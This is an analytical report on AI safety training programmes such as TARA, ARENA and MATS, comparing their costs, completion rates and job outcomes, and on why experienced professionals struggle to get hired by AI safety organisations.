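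The organisers chose 21 people from 46 applicants without interviewing anyone. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they attended at least ten sessions and finished a project. Nineteen did, and this 90% completion rate is very good for a part-time course that takes up every Saturday for three months. The deposit may have helped.

The participants liked the course, giving it 9.4 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. The weekly change of partner worked less well, because some pairs had very different levels of skill. Of the 19 who finished, 15 were more motivated to work in AI safety than before and one was less so. (TARA's later advert raises the share who were more motivated to 89%, but 15 of 19 is 79%.)

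TARA's whole cohort cost 18,880 Australian dollars (about £9,000), less than the estimate above for a single place at ARENA. The cost per participant was 899 dollars (£430), and one more student would have added only 382. However, the venues were free, and the organisers were volunteers or paid through other grants. Paying two organisers 50 dollars an hour each for 15 hours a week over 20 weeks would have raised the cost per participant to about 2,300 dollars (£1,100), still roughly a ninth of the cost of a place at ARENA.

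TARA relies on ARENA's exercises, so part of the saving comes from not having to write a course. The same is true of BASE's weekend course and of the 12-person Finnish bootcamp described in *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*.

When TARA's first cohort finished, one participant had a place on a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety jobs through their projects. TARA reports that six months later, 29% had joined further fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety jobs. It doesn't say how many people responded or whether anyone was in both groups.

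The latest figure, from *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, is clearer. Nine of the 15 graduates TARA could track had a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year, which TARA advertises as 60%. Counting the four graduates it could not track, the figure would be 47% if none of them had a fellowship or job and 68% if all of them did.

In Manifund's *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, TARA set targets in advance for at least 80% of participants to finish and more than half to move into AI safety jobs within 12 months. It met the completion target. It is unclear whether it met the jobs target, because the nine successes include fellowships, and some fellowships are part-time and unpaid.

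TARA has grown quickly. It accepted about 75 people in six cities, including Manila, Tokyo and Singapore, for its first course of 2026, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. For the second, it hoped to add cities such as Delhi, Bangalore and Taipei. TARA advertised teaching jobs at $80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks, that comes to about $14,560 per teacher, or $560 per student if each teacher has 26 students. TARA doesn't appear to have published a full report on the 2026 cohorts, so it is too early to say whether the quality has held up.

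### Whom each course reaches, and what difference it makes

| | ARENA | TARA's first cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 25 weekdays | 14 Saturdays, plus some study during the week |
| Offers as a share of applicants | 6% to 11% | 46% |
| Finished | 26 of 27 in 8.0 | 19 of 21 |
| Estimated cost to funders per participant | £9,700 | £430, or perhaps £1,100 with paid organisers |
| Latest published job results | Last day of the course | Within a year, for 15 of 19 graduates |

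(For 8.0, ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The table uses 35, which matches the 27 people who started plus the eight who couldn't come.)

ARENA reaches people from more countries because it pays for flights and visas. The 27 participants in ARENA 6.0 included people from Kenya, Argentina and the Philippines. TARA's part-time format reaches people who could never travel for a full-time program, as long as they live near one of its cities. About 45% of its first cohort worked full time, and the rest were students or in other situations. TARA doesn't appear to have published how many participants were women or had children. Without those figures, it's hard to tell whether the format helps the people it was meant for, since a parent without childcare may find Saturdays no easier than weekdays.

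ARENA's main advantage is probably its office at LISA. Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated being there 9.4 out of 10, and they met researchers and possible employers over lunch. TARA admits that it gave its first graduates too little help with what to do next and too few connections to the wider field. It also claims to keep at least 70% of the quality of a residential course, but gives no measurement of this. TARA could easily check by asking its participants ARENA's questions about skills before and after the course.

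Evidence of counterfactual impact is weak for both programs. TARA's 19 graduates estimated that they had, on average, a 42% chance of completing ARENA's exercises on their own. If they were right, about eight would have finished without TARA, and TARA made the difference for about 11. That second number could be higher, because people tend to be optimistic about finishing things alone. It could also be lower, because TARA taught only about half of the exercises, which would have been easier to finish alone than the full set.

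Completing a course doesn't mean changing career, and neither organisation has published a comparison of participants' careers with those of similar people who didn't take part. In the Polish mentoring trial, 46% of the women without a mentor found technology jobs anyway, so TARA's 60% could include many people who would have succeeded without it. ARENA's programme lead says it looked at applicants near the cut-off and found that attending made a difference, though perhaps only through the signal that having attended sends. ARENA hasn't published that analysis, which would be more useful than another satisfaction score.

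Both organisations also have comparison groups they could use now. TARA turned down 25 people in 2025 and could ask them what they are doing. ARENA has a better group, the 22 people who won places on 5.0, 7.0 or 8.0 and then couldn't attend. They passed the same selection as the participants, so they should be similar in ability and interest. Some will have dropped out because they found a job, and others may have joined a later course, so ARENA would need to ask each of them why they didn't come.

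## Getting hired after training

AI safety organisations have been asking for more staff, yet experienced professionals describe months of applications that lead nowhere. Interviews with some of them in 2026 suggest that organisations hire too slowly and are bad at judging outsiders. MATS instead attributes the problem to a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. Both explanations are probably right, but for different jobs.

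### Who took part in the interviews

The interviewers were trying to enter AI safety themselves, at their own expense. Their first article was about "generalists", people who do operations, management and similar work instead of research. For it, they contacted about 20 organisations, heard back from 12 and held seven interviews, two of them with the same person. They also received one written answer. Most contributors worked in governance or in field-building, such as running courses and fellowships.

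The second article added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people called joining the field the most complicated career change they had ever made.

The interviewers found most of the 18 people through responses to the first article, which described a field that is hard for outsiders to enter. People who had been hired easily had little reason to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found jobs from those still looking, and they admit they began with a solution in mind, a fellowship for generalists. The interviews are good evidence of how hiring can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

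### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

The second article describes a puzzling situation in which organisations say they lack people and receive hundreds of applications when they advertise, yet leave posts open for months. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. Many of these organisations also believe they have only a few years to make AI safe, so an empty post ought to worry them more than it would an ordinary employer.

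One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to go further. If 20 capable people apply for one job, 19 will be rejected even if the selection is perfect. This explains why good people get rejected, but it doesn't explain why posts stay empty.

The jobs that attract many applicants may be different from the ones that stay unfilled. Many people could apply to work on special projects, but few have run the operations of a growing research organisation. For senior operations jobs, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a choice between junior people who care about the mission and senior people who don't. The interviewers didn't count the unfilled posts or measure how long they stayed open, so their data can't be used to check this explanation.

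Large numbers of applications also make selection worse. Estimates of how long a reviewer spends on each candidate range from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so 670 applications would take between about six and 56 hours. A small organisation with no recruiter will be tempted to do the quicker review, which favours candidates whose experience a reviewer recognises at a glance.

Many organisations hire without sorting through a pile of applications. Nearly all the contributors to the first article said or implied that they usually fill generalist jobs through personal connections. The leader of one small research organisation said hiring wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had solved its last hiring problem. An organisation with a good network may therefore never notice a shortage of candidates, and equally good candidates outside that network may never hear about its jobs.

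### Eight stages in eight months

One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages in eight months. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and a work trial. The applicant would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry.

Seven of the professionals thought organisations were too cautious, and some had heard employers say they would rather leave a post empty than make a risky hire. They contrasted this with the field's willingness to take risks in grantmaking.

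As a rough calculation, suppose an organisation could be less cautious and hire in two months instead of eight, but the chance of a bad hire would rise from 10% to 20%. The faster process gains six months of work. The extra risk cancels that gain only if a bad hire does as much damage as losing 60 months of a good employee's work (6 ÷ 0.10). Few bad hires would be that harmful, though one who leaked an AI company's models might be. The employer's best argument, which this calculation leaves out, is that a longer search may also find a better person.

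Cautious hiring also takes up applicants' time. The interviewers estimate that 500 people completing a four-hour application spend 2,000 hours in total. Even if 90% of the applications were machine-written and took no effort, the rest would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, for one job. Five interviewees said applications took much longer than employers estimated. One found several essay questions on forms that were supposed to take half an hour.

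A technology professional described a faster method used by big companies, which offer the job to the first candidate who meets every requirement. A reader who had worked in regulated financial services added that firms there accept occasional bad hires as normal and worry more about unfilled posts. But a bad hire does far less harm to a bank than to a nonprofit with ten staff, where one person may be the whole finance department.

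### Judging unfamiliar experience

Many AI safety organisations began as research groups and now need people in communications, finance and management. Their staff often have no experience of hiring for these jobs. In eight accounts gathered through interviews, experienced candidates met hiring staff who were still learning how to assess them. Some of these staff relied heavily on questions written by AI. One candidate finished weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know the candidate's earlier work. In another account, a test measured a different skill from the main one in the job description.

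The adverts can be just as confusing. Five people described jobs that seemed to combine all the tasks the organisation hadn't got round to, and four complained about job titles that other industries don't use. A product manager who searches for "product manager" won't find a job that an employer has called something else. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, since it only requires rewriting the advert.

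Tests of familiarity with the community are harder to judge. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to reveal a candidate's values but depended on which events they had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they used the right vocabulary. A candidate can have either the vocabulary or a strong concern about AI risk without the other. Candidates can also face prejudice. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

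Several contributors to the first article thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience, who learned quickly and made the organisation much more efficient. But contributors disagreed about whether this applies to research managers, and *Talent Constraints* argues that people who design fellowships or advise donors need to know the field well.

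The more than ten hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot took a sensible middle position. They didn't need years of AI safety experience, but they wanted candidates to have thought seriously about AI risk and to be able to explain why the work mattered to them. (BlueDot goes on to recommend its own course as a way to show this, so it has an interest in the answer.)

Rejected candidates rarely find out which of these went wrong. Seven professionals named the lack of feedback as one of the main things to improve. Fellowships have the same problem. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that almost all of them tell people to apply again. Almost half recommend BlueDot, which is frustrating for applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good does much better, with seven versions of its letter for cases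 such as near misses and overqualified applicants.

Individual feedback takes time, and one reader of the comparison pointed out that in some countries it could expose an employer to legal claims. The same reader suggested telling all applicants what strong answers contained and what weak ones left out, in a summary that an employer could write once per vacancy.

### What employers see

Employers also have complaints, some of them serious. Recruiters told the interviewers about CVs that matched the job description too closely to be true. One recruiter had phoned applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

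Fellowships also receive a lot of machine-written text. A detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 summer 2026 applicants covered in MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answer to the most-answered essay question was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. MATS can't say whether reviewers penalised the flagged answers or those answers were simply worse.

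Even honest applicants with impressive CVs can disappoint. One organisation found that people with strong backgrounds in operations were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This supports employers' use of practical tests, and it should encourage outsiders, because a test lets them show what they can do without needing a reference. However, practical tests also take the most time. Paying candidates for the longer ones would make them easier to justify.

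In the February 2026 forum discussion *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a representative of 80,000 Hours said applicants with great credentials often lack the knowledge of the field and the particular skills a job requires. Another participant called this normal hiring, because an employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who can deliver fastest with the least supervision, not the one who could be great after a few months of training.

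### A shortage of people who can supervise

The rival explanation centres on supervision. After its 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS concluded that technical organisations can't take on all the juniors who want to join because they have too few senior researchers to guide them. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. If the field had 300 senior researchers who could each supervise three juniors, it could employ 900 juniors, and training more wouldn't raise that number.

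Organisations in this position hire only people who need little supervision. According to MATS, they trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a respected colleague, more than interviews, credentials or even publications. Employers also have a better reason for caution than the interviewed professionals acknowledged, because a bad hire uses up the time of the scarcest staff. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get internal approval to hire them.

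Job adverts fit this account. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. The count covers a single day and leaves out the leading AI companies and unadvertised jobs. Even so, four jobs is very few when more than 2,000 people are expected to finish research fellowships that year.

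Competition for those fellowships has also grown enormously, as the figures for MATS show.

| MATS programme | Acceptance rate | How it was calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | First programme with open applications |
| Winter 2023–24 | 15% | 63 fellows from 429 applicants |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | Share of first-stage applicants; about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| Summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |

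MATS changed its application process between the last two rows, so the small rise in its acceptance rate may not mean much. The rate fell over the longer term mainly because applications grew fivefold between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, while the number of places no more than doubled. Other programmes have similarly low acceptance rates. Pivotal, a research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants.

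When MATS still accepted about 15% of applicants, its co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. A low acceptance rate alone wouldn't prove that. Larger applicant pools haven't visibly improved the quality of fellows. Completed applications ranged from 878 to 1,454 across the four cohorts before summer 2026, according to MATS, but mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten.

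MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2025–26, so plenty of people are willing to mentor. The shortage is either of mentors whom its advisers rate highly or of the money and space to take more of them. Some critics add that large employers press fellowships to train people who carry out research quickly, when the field is short of people who can lead it. A MATS representative replied that most mentors want research skill and expect strategic judgement to develop on the job.

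The shortage of supervisors explains why a capable 23-year-old can't get a research job, but not why someone with 15 years of management experience can't get an operations job. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), drawing on a conversation with Kidd, lists research managers and executives among the people the field most needs. It argues that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Anyone who has managed a team of 30 or more could also be valuable, even without much experience of AI.

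The experienced managers that organisations want are much the same kinds of people as the professionals interviewed. If organisations badly need them and they can't get into the field, hiring practices are probably part of the problem. The best way to check would be to follow applicants with management experience through hiring for research management jobs, since nobody knows how many of the 18 professionals applied for one.

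### Where fellows go

In an advert for its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up. *Talent Constraints* warns against assuming that other fellowships get equally good results, because MATS is unusually prestigious.

Such a figure can include independent researchers as well as people with jobs. In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be valuable, but it often means relying on a series of short grants. About 85 alumni didn't reply, so the share of all alumni working on alignment in either way could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%.

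Mentors were more cautious about fellows' job prospects. MATS reports that after the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 self-selected respondents, and MATS gives results by cohort for 106 of them. Combining the cohorts puts 95% of these people at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies. Both figures can be right only if most respondents were counted in both categories. In one group of recent fellows, all 18 supposedly worked at a leading company. MATS's written summary gives a much lower range for AI safety organisations, from 50% to 80% or more. The employer figures are not reliable unless MATS can explain the difference.

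The answers about what helped are more believable. Thirty-two alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional contacts. Skills were the most common single answer, but contacts, CVs and references together received more than twice as many mentions as skills did, which is consistent with MATS's conclusion that connections and credentials matter more.

Anthropic's fellowship leads to jobs more directly. Anthropic launched it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed at mid-career technical professionals, and particularly encouraged applications from groups underrepresented in technology. The first fellows started in March 2025. More than 200 people have taken part, and Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full-time to work on safety.

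If that share held for 200 people, Anthropic would hire 70 of them, a large number for a company where Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff, even if that count was too low. The fellowship works as a paid, four-month job interview that lets Anthropic see candidates' real work, the evidence MATS found employers trust most. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

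Some of these people could have got a job at Anthropic without the fellowship. Neither of its announcements gives the number of women, parents or career changers among the fellows, so they don't show whether the early encouragement of underrepresented groups had any effect.

### Who bears the cost of these hiring practices

Long, unpaid applications are hardest on parents and on people who can't leave their jobs. At least three of the interviewed professionals had given up stable, well-paid work while supporting families. Three said they could afford the change but knew others who couldn't. Seven had come to feel they couldn't keep trying, and five had started their own projects instead.

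*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field without getting any contracted work. Marais, a freelance web developer, could at least arrange her own hours. At MATS, repeat applicants do much better than first-time applicants, but only some people can afford to keep applying.

In-person work tests that last several days add travel and visa costs for applicants abroad and childcare costs for parents. Tests of community knowledge are hardest on career changers and people who live far from the main hubs. They may also disadvantage women, who are less likely than men to find effective altruism through its blogs and forums. However, women who hear about it from friends may learn the vocabulary from them.

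Relying on trusted references hurts anyone who has no insider to vouch for them, including women who lost a mentor by turning him down.

AI-text detectors create another risk for applicants abroad. MATS warns that its detector can wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to edit their English. Professor Kizilcec told QS Insights, a higher education magazine, that such tools are "known to be biased against non-native English writers". An employer that rejected every flagged application would probably turn away some honest applicants from the Global South.

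Sharing the work of selection would reduce several of these burdens. At present, even when candidates have agreed to let organisations share their details, someone has to do it by hand. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, Singh (2026) describes asking a contact at another organisation for its list, searching it manually and then exporting the right names. One interviewee suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysis, and federal agencies accepted the result for two-year paid placements. To do something similar, AI safety's many separate employers would first have to agree on what to test.

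Most of these effects on particular groups are inferred from how the practices work. The interviewers didn't compare men with women or parents with other applicants. MATS has compared men and women only in selection for its fellowship, where it found similar success rates. A parent might manage one fellowship application but not an eight-month hiring process.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry. Using AI in recruitment changed the mix of potential hires, and in some cases more than doubled women's share of the top applicants. AI safety employers' own tools may not have the same effect, but employers could run similar experiments to measure how their hiring methods affect women.

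Employers could start more simply by recording who drops out or fails at each stage. One organisation makes too few hires to compare men's and women's success rates, but if ten pooled their records, they would have thousands of applicants and probably hundreds of people who reached a work test. If parents or people abroad kept withdrawing at the work test, employers would know to shorten it.
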